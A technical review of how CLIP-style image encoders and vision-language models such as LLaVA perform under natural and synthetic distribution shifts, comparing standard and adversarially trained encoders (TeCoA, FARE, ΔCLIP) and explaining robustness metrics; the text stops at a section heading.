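# Robustness of vision-language models to synthetic image distribution shifts

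## Encoders, distribution shifts and how the gap is measured

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that relates images to text. Some VLMs match images with captions, and others answer questions about images in words. Both kinds contain an image encoder, a neural network that turns an image into one or more vectors (lists of numbers). The rest of the model receives only those vectors, not the pixels.

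A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images researchers usually test a model on and the images it processes elsewhere. Natural shifts come from collecting different photographs, while synthetic shifts are produced by computer, for instance by adding noise, swapping a background, rendering a 3D object or generating the whole image. Accuracy usually falls under a shift, though it rises on some synthetic datasets and nearly collapses on others.

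Researchers have also hardened some encoders against adversarial perturbations, which are imperceptible pixel changes that an attacker computes to cause an error. Robustness to these attacks is different from robustness to synthetic images, and there is little direct evidence of how hardened encoders handle images generated from scratch.

### From pixels to an answer

The encoder in many open VLMs comes from OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query.

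CLIP consists of an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\psi$ that output vectors in the same space. Each training step encodes a batch of $N$ image-text pairs (here, $N = 32{,}768$) and computes the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, for each of the $N \times N$ image-text combinations. Minimizing the loss raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2-N$ false ones. This trains the model to match each image to its text and each text to its image.

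Zero-shot classification reuses the matching game on a task for which CLIP had no specific training. The user turns each of $K$ class names into a sentence $t_k$, such as "A photo of a dog", and encodes the sentences. The prediction for an image $x$ is the class whose sentence vector lies closest to the image vector:

$$\hat{y}(x)=\underset{k=1,\dots,K}{\arg\max}\;\cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)\big).$$

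On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs. A zero-shot score depends on the wording of the sentences as well as on the encoder. Putting the class name into "A photo of a ..." added 1.3 points on ImageNet, and averaging over 80 such templates added another 3.5. The class name alone can be ambiguous, since ImageNet has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the machine.

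LLaVA is the best-known open design for getting from CLIP's vectors to answers in words. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, joined a CLIP encoder of the type ViT-L/14 to Vicuna, an open large language model. For an image $X_v$ the encoder $g$ produces a grid of features $Z_v = g(X_v)$, and a trainable matrix $W$ converts them into vectors of the same size as the language model's word vectors:

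$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v.$$

The language model receives $H_v$ alongside the question, processes it like a sequence of extra words, and generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training has two stages. The first updates only $W$, using 595,000 image-caption pairs. The second updates both $W$ and the language model, using 158,000 examples of questions and instructions with answers. The encoder stays frozen in both stages.

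Later models keep this design but change its components. The version of LLaVA-1.5 that *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) builds on has a CLIP encoder for images of 336 by 336 pixels and replaces $W$ with a small two-layer network. LLaVA-OneVision, which *Learning an Image Editing Model without Image Editing Pairs* (2025) uses, replaces CLIP with SigLIP, a related encoder.

Because the language model gets no other information about the image, a fault in $Z_v$ passes into $H_v$ and can reach the answer unless the question or the model's general knowledge compensates for it. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) isolated this effect by replacing only the encoder in LLaVA-1.5. It scored captions of COCO photographs with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions and can exceed 100. With the original CLIP encoder, adversarial perturbations cut the score from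 115.5 to 3.1. With a hardened encoder, the score under attack was 40.9, but hardening also lowered the score on unperturbed photographs, to 102.4 with that encoder and 88.3 with another.

### How adversarial training changes the encoder

The hardening method is adversarial training, which means training on images perturbed so as to cause the largest error. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

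$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its label, $L$ for the loss and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of permitted perturbations. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the permitted change $\delta$ that increases the current model's loss the most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produced.

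The size of $\mathcal{S}$ is the perturbation budget. Most work on CLIP limits the largest change to any single colour value, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. Digital photographs normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of $\varepsilon = 4/255$ lets each value change by at most four steps, about 1.6% of the range. All the values can change at once, each in the direction that does the most damage.

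Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, clips the result back into the budget, and repeats:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big).$$

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and reached nearly the same loss every time. Based on this, they conjecture that a model robust to PGD will also resist other gradient-based attacks. Their experiments used small images from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

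Adversarial training adds several attack steps to every training step. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the extra computation is often five to ten times the normal amount. Most groups lack the computing power to train a model on CLIP's scale this way, so the earliest methods briefly fine-tuned the finished CLIP encoder instead. The result of any such procedure is called robust CLIP.

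TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) is the supervised version. Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, fine-tuned the image encoder so that an attacked image still lands near the sentence for its correct class. Schlarmann and colleagues write the loss, for labelled ImageNet photographs, in a form equivalent to

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(x,y)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))}},$$

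where $z$ is the perturbed image. This is the zero-shot classifier from above with a standard classification loss on top and an attack inside. Mao and colleagues reported an average improvement in robustness of over 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

The name TeCoA refers to more than one recipe. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that the original used a budget of 1/255 and only two PGD steps, and adopts the stronger ten-step version that Schlarmann and colleagues introduced. An appendix to *Robust CLIP* compares the two recipes at the same budget on a small encoder, and the newer one does significantly better on ImageNet and other datasets. TeCoA scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare without checking the settings.

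Schlarmann and colleagues found two faults in the TeCoA loss. It uses only the sentences for ImageNet's classes, so image vectors can lose their alignment with other text. It also uses cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so fine-tuning may freely change the length of the image vectors. This doesn't harm zero-shot classification, but it can affect LLaVA, which uses the vectors without normalizing their length.

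Their alternative, FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), dispenses with labels and text altogether. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{Org}}$, and penalises the distance between the new vector for a perturbed image and the old vector for the clean one:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

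The permitted choices of $z$ include the unperturbed image, so a small loss also keeps the encoder's output on clean images close to the original. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that when the two image vectors are close, their cosine similarities to any text are close too. A FARE encoder can therefore replace the original encoder in LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model. Fine-tuning takes two passes over ImageNet, about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. The number after an encoder's name gives its training budget, which is 4/255 for FARE4 and TeCoA4 and 2/255 for FARE2 and TeCoA2.

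Schlarmann and colleagues applied both methods by fine-tuning on ImageNet photographs, so neither loss directly constrains the encoder on rendered objects or generated scenes. The proof about cosine similarities does not help here, because it applies only to images whose new and old vectors are close. FARE's target is also CLIP's own output, so if CLIP embeds an unfamiliar image in the wrong place, the FARE objective does not correct the error. If a FARE encoder beat CLIP on a synthetic set, the improvement would have to be a side effect of the training.

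Wang and colleagues took the expensive route and trained adversarially from scratch. They suspected that brief fine-tuning on a dataset as small as ImageNet overfits and damages what CLIP had learned. Their encoder, ΔCLIP, minimises CLIP's own contrastive loss $L_{\text{con}}$ on attacked images,

$$\min_{\phi}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L_{\text{con}}(x+\delta,\,\text{captions}),$$

over DataComp-1B, a web collection of image-text pairs, with original and machine-written captions in equal parts. To save computation they started with images of 112 by 112 pixels and two attack steps, and finished at 336 by 336 pixels with four. They then applied the same idea to LLaVA, perturbing images so that the language model mispredicts the next token and training it to predict correctly anyway. With the ordinary CLIP encoder this second step wrecked the model; with ΔCLIP it added robustness.

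ΔCLIP is a larger network than the TeCoA and FARE encoders (ViT-H/14 against ViT-L/14) and was trained on different data as well as with a different objective, so a difference in scores cannot be attributed to adversarial pre-training alone. A fairer comparison, with networks of the same size, is possible at least in principle, because Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) extended FARE to ViT-H/14 and the larger ViT-g/14 in *Robustness in Both Domains*. They also point out that changing a single character can mislead CLIP's text encoder, and none of the image-side methods protects against that.

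Newer fine-tuning methods mostly recombine these ingredients. According to *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), PMG-AFT combines an adversarial task loss with a term that keeps predictions close to those of the original CLIP, and AdvFLYP fine-tunes on image-text pairs from the web. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports a mean robustness gain of 6.4% over FARE across 15 datasets, measured as accuracy under PGD attack. Such a gain may or may not carry over to computer-edited or computer-generated images.

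### Natural and synthetic shifts

The usual distinction between natural and synthetic shifts comes from Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They call a shift natural if the test set contains only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone modified existing images to test robustness. Natural shifts include ImageNet-V2, a new set of images collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows household objects in varied scenes. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) lists lighting, geography and the crowdsourcing process as typical sources of natural variation.

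Defining synthetic shifts as modified images excludes images that did not start as photographs. These were a minor concern in 2020, but the term now needs to cover any change made by computer. The images then fall into four groups, according to how much of a photograph they retain.

Corrupted images are photographs whose content is unchanged but whose pixels have been degraded by noise, blur, simulated fog or heavy compression. Style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the textures of another picture, is closely related. Edited images keep one part of a photograph, usually the object, and replace or move another, such as the background. Rendered images come from graphics software that draws a 3D model, so the experimenter can set the pose, size and lighting exactly. In fully generated images, a model such as a diffusion model produces every pixel, generally from a text prompt, in which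 case the label is only as reliable as the match between prompt and picture. These categories overlap, since an image generator may also supply the new background in an edited photograph.

Adversarial perturbations come out of a computer too, and Taori and colleagues list them among the synthetic shifts. They differ from the four groups in one respect that matters a great deal here: the attacker computes them against a particular model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), the source of the widely used ImageNet-C test with its 75 corruptions, makes the difference precise. Corruption robustness is an average,

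$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\Pr\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\big],$$

over corruptions $c$ that come from a distribution $C$ chosen without regard to the classifier $f$. Adversarial robustness is performance in the worst case, on small perturbations made for that classifier. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier proof that networks can withstand random noise and still fall to an attack.

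Taori and colleagues studied 204 ImageNet classifiers. Among the models with some robustness method or extra training data, robustness to attacks had essentially no correlation with robustness on ImageNet-V2 (−0.05), while robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.24. These classifiers predate CLIP, so the numbers may not transfer, but they are reason enough to treat robustness to attacks as a separate quantity and to measure performance on synthetic images directly.

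### Gap, relative drop and effective robustness

The simplest measure is the accuracy gap, which is accuracy on a reference set, usually the ImageNet validation images, minus accuracy on the shifted set, in percentage points. A model that scores 75% on the reference set and 60% on the shifted set has a gap of 15 points. A negative gap means the model did better on the shifted images. The relative drop is the gap divided by the reference accuracy, or 20% in this example.

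Treating a gap as a model's failure assumes that a perfect model would have no gap. Taori and colleagues satisfied this assumption by choosing natural test sets whose labels people had carefully checked. It needs to be checked again for generated images, because even a perfect model would be marked wrong on an image that doesn't match its label.

Gaps have a further weakness, which is that models with different reference accuracies start from different places. On many shifts, accuracy on the shifted set rises predictably with accuracy on the reference set. Taori and colleagues fitted this trend on 78 standard ImageNet models, after a logit transformation ($\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$ for accuracy $a$) that makes the points fall close to a straight line. The fitted trend gives a baseline $\beta$, the shifted accuracy one should expect at a given reference accuracy. Effective robustness is whatever a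 model $f$ achieves beyond that:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{reference}}(f)\big).$$

Suppose standard models that score 60% on the reference set typically score 40% on a shifted set, and those that score 80% typically score 65%. We then test two new models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| Shifted accuracy | 45% | 65% |
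| Accuracy gap | 15 points | 15 points |
| Relative drop | 25% | 18.75% |
| Baseline prediction | 40% | 65% |
| Effective robustness | +5 points | 0 points |

Models A and B have identical gaps, but A scores 5 points higher on the shifted images than expected for a standard model of its accuracy, while B scores exactly as expected. The relative drop reverses this ranking and makes B look more robust. B is still the better choice for someone who needs the most correct answers on the shifted images.

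This matters for robust CLIP because adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on clean images. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is a modified model's accuracy on shifted data minus that of the same model before modification. This measure is unrelated to the relative drop. On a natural test of consistency across video frames, their adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. But relative robustness among the ResNet-50 models averaged −8.5 points, meaning that adversarial training had lowered their accuracy on the test.

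Effective robustness also requires a reliable baseline. Taori and colleagues warn that other shifts may follow other trends, and a benchmark that reports only a handful of models has too few to fit a trend. In such cases, only the plain gap can be used.

Comparing gaps across benchmarks can be misleading because the benchmarks may differ in their number of classes and answer format, and their test images may have been selected using particular models.

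The number of classes affects the measured gap because zero-shot classification gets easier with fewer wrong options. An image that CLIP classifies correctly among 1,000 classes stays correct among any 200 of them that include the right one, and some that it misclassified are now classified correctly. If the shifted set has 200 classes and the reference set has 1,000, the gap comes out too small. Taori and colleagues avoid this by cutting the reference set down to the classes of the shifted set. Class names can also distort the gap. For the class "person" in one video dataset, an ImageNet classifier has to pool its predictions for baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. Radford and colleagues instead gave CLIP each dataset's own class names, which raised average effective robustness by 5 points with no change to the encoder.

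Answer formats differ mainly between CLIP and models such as LLaVA. CLIP picks from a list. LLaVA may answer a four-option question, where blind guessing scores 25% on average, or write freely, where the score depends on whether the marking scheme accepts "couch" for "sofa". Caption scores such as CIDEr are not percentages. A 15-point gap in one format has no fixed equivalent in another, so the safest comparison keeps the format constant and changes only the images or only the encoder.

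Selecting test images by difficulty is the subtlest of the three problems. Difficulty filtering keeps only the images that a chosen model, the surrogate, gets wrong. ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs, contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and Taori and colleagues found that the trend in results bends sharply at exactly that model's ImageNet accuracy. Models with lower ImageNet accuracy scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each further point on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. The same thing happened with Swag, a filtered test of common sense in language. The best model scored 59% at publication, and a new model, BERT, scored 86% two months later. A large gap on a filtered set may therefore reflect a model's similarity to the surrogate as much as the kind of image. This matters for ImageNet-D, a set of generated images that went through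 a similar filter.

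## Standard and adversarially trained CLIP on natural distribution shifts

Researchers usually measure natural shifts with five test sets, all of which take their classes from ImageNet:

- ImageNet-V2 repeats ImageNet's collection procedure with new photographs and slight changes in the crowdsourcing.
- ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs, from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, that a ResNet-50 got wrong.
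- ImageNet-R collects renditions of ImageNet classes, such as artworks and patterns.
- ImageNet-Sketch consists of black-and-white sketches of ImageNet classes, which its makers found by image search.
- For ObjectNet, crowd workers photographed household objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

Sketches and artworks count as natural shifts because researchers collected them without modifying them. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung et al., 2026) reports that the filter for ImageNet-A kept a photograph only if a ResNet-50 gave the correct class less than 15% confidence. People still recognise about 90% of the ImageNet-A images.

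### Where standard CLIP's robustness comes from

When OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, it reported that zero-shot CLIP shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural shifts by up to 75% compared with existing ImageNet classifiers. The results were averaged over the five sets above and two sets of video frames. On ImageNet-V2, CLIP lost about 6 points, while most ImageNet classifiers lost about 12. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) later compared several CLIP models with standard classifiers and found that every CLIP model had higher effective robustness on natural shifts.

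CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in so many ways that the cause of its robustness wasn't obvious. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, by Alex Fang and colleagues, examined five possible causes: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, language supervision during training, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains the model to match images with text. Size was already an unlikely cause, because earlier work had found that training on a random subset of the same data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

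To test language supervision, Fang and colleagues built ImageNet-Captions, which pairs 463,622 labelled ImageNet training images with their original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags. They trained one network on the captions, as in CLIP, and a conventional classifier with the same image encoder on the labels. Both kinds of model fell on roughly the same trend line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but didn't move the model off the line.

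The converse experiment kept the varied images and removed nearly all the language. It used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training produces some effective robustness. The researchers first trained an encoder on the images alone with SimCLR, which trains a network to match two altered versions of the same image, and then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 11% of images whose text contained exactly one ImageNet class name. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the full captions. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

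The remaining candidates did not explain CLIP's robustness either. In over a hundred experiments with different test sentences, any rise in effective robustness came with a fall in accuracy, and mixing CLIP's predictions with random guesses had the same effect. Contrastive methods trained on ImageNet images showed little or no effective robustness. This leaves the variety of the training images as the main cause. Language helps mostly because captions make it easier to assemble varied images without labelling them.

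The usual adversarial training methods for CLIP, such as TeCoA and FARE, fine-tune the encoder on ImageNet photographs, which are less varied than CLIP's original training images. If that original variety made CLIP robust to natural shifts, this fine-tuning could undo some of the benefit.

### The cost of hardening on unperturbed images

Wang and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained encoders. The scores below are zero-shot accuracies in per cent on images without adversarial perturbations. OpenCLIP is a standard model trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of web images. All the encoders are ViT-L/14 networks except the larger ΔCLIP. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

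| Encoder | ImageNet | V2 | A | R | ObjectNet | Sketch | Mean of five shifts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 75.5 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 87.8 | 68.9 | 59.6 | 71.4 | 4.1 |
| CLIP, 336 pixels | 76.6 | 70.9 | 77.5 | 89.1 | 71.7 | 61.0 | 74.0 | 2.6 |
| OpenCLIP | 72.8 | 65.4 | 46.5 | 84.9 | 59.9 | 59.6 | 63.3 | 9.5 |
| FARE2 | 74.5 | 67.3 | 40.6 | 85.5 | 53.4 | 59.7 | 61.3 | 13.2 |
| FARE4 | 70.8 | 62.2 | 23.7 | 80.2 | 43.9 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 17.5 |
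| TeCoA2 | 80.1 | 70.5 | 32.5 | 80.1 | 47.6 | 58.4 | 57.8 | 22.3 |
| TeCoA4 | 74.9 | 64.1 | 19.8 | 74.4 | 39.6 | 54.2 | 50.4 | 24.5 |
| ΔCLIP, 336 pixels | 74.8 | 66.7 | 46.1 | 91.3 | 63.3 | 68.3 | 67.1 | 7.7 |

ImageNet accuracy alone does not show most of the damage from adversarial fine-tuning. TeCoA4 is within a point of standard CLIP on ImageNet, and TeCoA2 beats CLIP by 4.6 points, which is unsurprising for an encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels. But the average gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on the shifted datasets is about 4 points for CLIP, 17 for FARE4 and 24 for TeCoA4. The gap is about 8 points for ΔCLIP, which was adversarially trained from the start on web images.

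These averages are a rough guide at best. ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each have only 200 classes, which makes their gaps to the 1,000-class ImageNet test look too small. This is probably part of why CLIP scores 12.3 points higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet. ObjectNet also shares only some of ImageNet's classes, and Wang and colleagues do not give ImageNet scores for these smaller sets of classes. ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch cover all 1,000 classes, and their average gap is about 11 points for both CLIP and FARE4, 16 for TeCoA4 and 7 for ΔCLIP.

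Comparing two encoders on the same test set avoids the problem, because the list of classes is the same for both. FARE4's accuracy is 2.9 points lower than CLIP's on ImageNet-Sketch and 7.6 points lower on both ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R, not far from the 4.7-point drop on ImageNet itself. The drop is 25 points on ObjectNet (from 68.9% to 43.9%) and 47 points on ImageNet-A (from 70.8% to 23.7%). ImageNet-A accounts for almost two-thirds of the increase in the average gap, and ObjectNet for most of the rest.

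The way ImageNet-A was filtered might explain FARE4's loss on that set, but it doesn't explain TeCoA's. Taori and colleagues found that, for classifiers more accurate than the filter itself, accuracy changes eight times as fast on ImageNet-A as on ImageNet. At that rate, FARE4's loss of 4.7 points on ImageNet would correspond to a loss of nearly 40 on ImageNet-A. But TeCoA4 lost just 0.6 points on ImageNet and 51 on ImageNet-A, while TeCoA2 gained on ImageNet and still lost 38 on ImageNet-A. ObjectNet had no such filter, and every fine-tuned encoder lost at least 15 points there.

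Jia and colleagues independently found a change in the same direction. The six adversarially trained encoders they tested, four FARE and two TeCoA, averaged 34.17% on ImageNet-A, below standard CLIP. Their heatmaps, which estimate which parts of an image influence the output, don't explain the difference, because both standard and adversarially trained CLIP produced diffuse maps in cluttered ImageNet-A scenes.

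It is unclear why sketches avoid the drop in accuracy seen on ordinary photographs of household objects. One possibility is that small, cluttered or oddly angled objects have to be recognised from faint detail, which a perturbation of 4/255 can overwrite. Adversarial training would discourage an encoder from relying on such detail, but not on a bold outline on white paper, which would survive the perturbation. None of these experiments tests that idea, and the sketches differ from the photographs in many other ways.

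### Does ImageNet fine-tuning narrow the encoder?

Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting on ImageNet, and their results on other datasets fit this explanation quite well. On Caltech 101, a set of everyday objects and animals, FARE4 scores 84.7%, slightly above CLIP's 83.3%. It does much worse than CLIP on more specialised subjects, scoring 63.8% against 77.9% on car models and 58.0% against 79.2% on flower species. TeCoA4, which also fits ImageNet's labels, scores 37.8% and 38.4% on the same two sets. ΔCLIP scores 91.7% on cars and 77.0% on flowers, so adversarial training doesn't always destroy specialised knowledge.

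However, ΔCLIP isn't a well-matched comparison for the TeCoA and FARE encoders. It is a larger network and processes images at 336 by 336 pixels, while they use 224 by 224. For standard CLIP, the higher-resolution version gains 6.7 points on ImageNet-A and 2.8 on ObjectNet, the two sets where the hardened encoders do worst. ΔCLIP's training also added a captioning objective and used about 5.8 billion image samples in total. FARE's fine-tuning made two passes over ImageNet, or roughly 2.6 million samples, so the two models differ by a factor of over 2,000 in the amount of adversarial training and also in the variety of images used.

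The standard models' results show how much the original training data matters. OpenCLIP, which was not adversarially trained, scores 46.5% on ImageNet-A, almost the same as ΔCLIP's 46.1%. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's private training data tends to give its models an advantage on ImageNet-A, so adversarial training may have little to do with why ΔCLIP scores about 25 points below CLIP on this set. FARE4 and TeCoA4 started from OpenAI's encoder, which had that advantage, but scored well below OpenCLIP.

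Comparing FARE2 with FARE4 isolates the cause better because it holds the data fixed. The two use the same starting encoder, ImageNet photographs and loss, but differ in the perturbation budget. Doubling the budget lowers accuracy from 40.6% to 23.7% on ImageNet-A and from 53.4% to 43.9% on ObjectNet. Exposure to ImageNet cannot explain these drops because it was the same for both encoders.

If FARE's attack budget were zero, its loss would compare the original encoder's vector for each photograph with itself, so the loss would be zero and training would leave the encoder unchanged. The attack forces the encoder to change, and the loss holds it to CLIP's original output only on ImageNet images. On this reading, the damage requires both a strong attack that pushes the encoder away from CLIP and a narrow dataset that leaves its output unconstrained on most other kinds of images. That would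 explain why ΔCLIP does fairly well despite training against strong attacks, though nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

Adapting CLIP to ImageNet without adversarial attacks gives a rough idea of how much robustness it loses because of the training data alone. CLIP's developers froze the encoder and fitted a new linear classifier to its vectors using ImageNet's labelled photographs. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet but fell on four of the shifted sets, by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. These losses are small, and the smallest is on ImageNet-A, where adversarially trained encoders lose the most accuracy. The comparison is limited because this experiment changed only the classifier, while adversarial fine-tuning changes the encoder itself.

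Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, did change the encoder and measured shape bias, the share of correct predictions that follow an object's shape when its texture points to a different class. For a small CLIP encoder, ViT-B/32, ordinary classification training on ImageNet reduced shape bias from 0.575 to 0.401, while training on the same images with CLIP's contrastive loss reduced it only to 0.561. A second encoder showed the same pattern. The drop in shape bias may therefore come more from the training objective than from the ImageNet photographs. Tu and colleagues suggest that methods which preserve the link between image and text vectors also preserve shape bias. This might partly explain why FARE, which stays closer to CLIP's original vectors, loses less than TeCoA in most of the comparisons above.

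The most informative experiment would keep the brief fine-tuning but replace ImageNet with varied web images. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) tests a similar approach, AdvFLYP, and its results suggest that better data alone is not enough to preserve CLIP's zero-shot abilities. Attacks computed against the contrastive loss distorted the web images' vectors, and training on the attacked images could damage the encoder. Penalising large changes in the vectors helped preserve the zero-shot abilities. The paper reports accuracy on 14 downstream datasets, so its results don't establish how the method would perform on ImageNet-A or ObjectNet.

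One result counts against explaining the loss of accuracy by narrow training data alone. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, CLIP scores 62.6% and OpenCLIP 62.3%, but ΔCLIP scores 37.8% despite its billion-image training set. FARE4 scores lower still, at 18.2%. Adversarial training itself may cause some of the loss, and varied data may reduce the loss without removing it.

### From the encoder to the VLM

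When a language model uses an adversarially trained CLIP encoder, some of the encoder's loss of accuracy carries over, even on ordinary photographs. Wang and colleagues built LLaVA models on different encoders and tested them on VQAv2, a general benchmark of questions about images. Accuracy was 71.5% with the standard CLIP encoder, 66.4% with FARE4 and 61.8% with TeCoA4. On TextVQA, where the model has to read text in the image, the scores were 37.0%, 26.2% and 19.5%, in the same order. In a separate comparison on VQAv2, LLaVA with ΔCLIP roughly matched a standard LLaVA at the same resolution, scoring 75.9% against 76.6%.

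The exception was VizWiz, whose questions come from visually impaired people. LLaVA scored 55.7% there with TeCoA4 and 55.4% with FARE4, slightly above the 54.1% of standard CLIP and the 52.2% of ΔCLIP, so encoder quality does not determine the score on every task. None of these benchmarks measures the gap between a reference set and a shifted version of it, so they provide little evidence about whether the language model widens or narrows the encoder's gap.

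Jia and colleagues connected standard and robust CLIP encoders to the same question-answering module and tested them on questions GPT-4o wrote about ImageNet-A photographs. They also tested classification and segmentation (marking an object's outline). Robust CLIP did worse than standard CLIP in most cases across the three tasks. But the question-answering module is a small, older design without a large language model, and they caution that frozen encoders with added components may not behave like complete vision-language systems.

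Most published evidence on complete VLMs comes from other test sets. *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) reports that CLIP, LLaVA, GPT-4V, Gemini and several others all exceeded 96% on PACS, which mixes photographs with art, cartoons and sketches. Scores this high leave little room for a language model to help or hurt. On VLCS, which combines several photographic datasets, all the models exceeded 80% and LLaVA exceeded 90%.

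The most direct comparison comes from *VLM Robustness*, a set of informal, unreviewed notes from 2025 on over 60 VLMs and over 60 image encoders. It turns ImageNet and its variants into questions with five possible answers, so the number of options is the same for the reference and shifted sets. Randomly chosen wrong answers made the questions too easy, so the notes instead use classes similar in meaning to the correct one.

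A VLM's robustness depends mainly on its encoder, and SigLIP-based models are more robust than CLIP-based ones. VLMs are also more robust on average than encoders alone, meaning that their accuracy under shift is closer to their accuracy on the reference set. Changing the prompt, the language model or the image resolution did not move models off the common trend. The notes propose, mainly as a theory, that a question helps the model select the relevant evidence from the encoder's output. They discuss only standard encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP, so they don't show whether a language model could also recover part of the accuracy that FARE or TeCoA loses on ImageNet-A.

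An encoder's training history does affect how well multimodal models built on it resist adversarial attacks. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) mapped the outputs of various adversarially trained encoders into CLIP's vector space and used them in multimodal models. Encoders with adversarial pre-training on web-scale data made the resulting models more resistant to attacks than encoders adversarially trained on ImageNet alone. This parallels ΔCLIP's advantage on natural shifts, but resistance to attacks and robustness to natural shifts are separate quantities.

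A small gap in a VLM's answers can also be misleading. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) added noise, blur and snow to photographs and compared the effect at several stages inside VLMs. The damage was smaller in the final answers than at the earlier stages. The paper's explanation is that visual information passes poorly into the answers to begin with, so they only appear robust.

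## Photographs corrupted or restyled by computer

The simplest synthetic shifts, such as noise, blur and fog, change a photograph's pixels but not its content. Adversarial perturbations do the same, but hardening an encoder against them improves performance on a few of these corruptions and greatly harms it on others.

### What ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet change

ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption to the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, each at five severities, which makes 3.75 million images. The types fall into four groups:

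- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (the graininess of pictures taken in poor light) and impulse noise (random pixels switched to extreme values).
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, camera motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and extra brightness.
- Digital: reduced contrast, an elastic transform that stretches small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

The usual summary score averages accuracy over the five severities $s$ of each corruption $c$, and then over the 15 types:

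$$\text{acc}_C=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\text{acc}_{c,s}.$$

Every corruption type has the same weight, so the three kinds of noise together count three times as much as fog. Some papers instead report the mean corruption error, where lower is better. It is calculated by dividing a model's error on each type by that of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and averaging the results. Either average can hide that a model improves on some corruptions and gets worse on others.

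Stylized-ImageNet uses style transfer to replace the textures in photographs while keeping the shapes. A classifier that recognises cats mainly by the texture of their fur should fail on these images, and one that relies on outlines should do better.

### Standard CLIP loses its advantage

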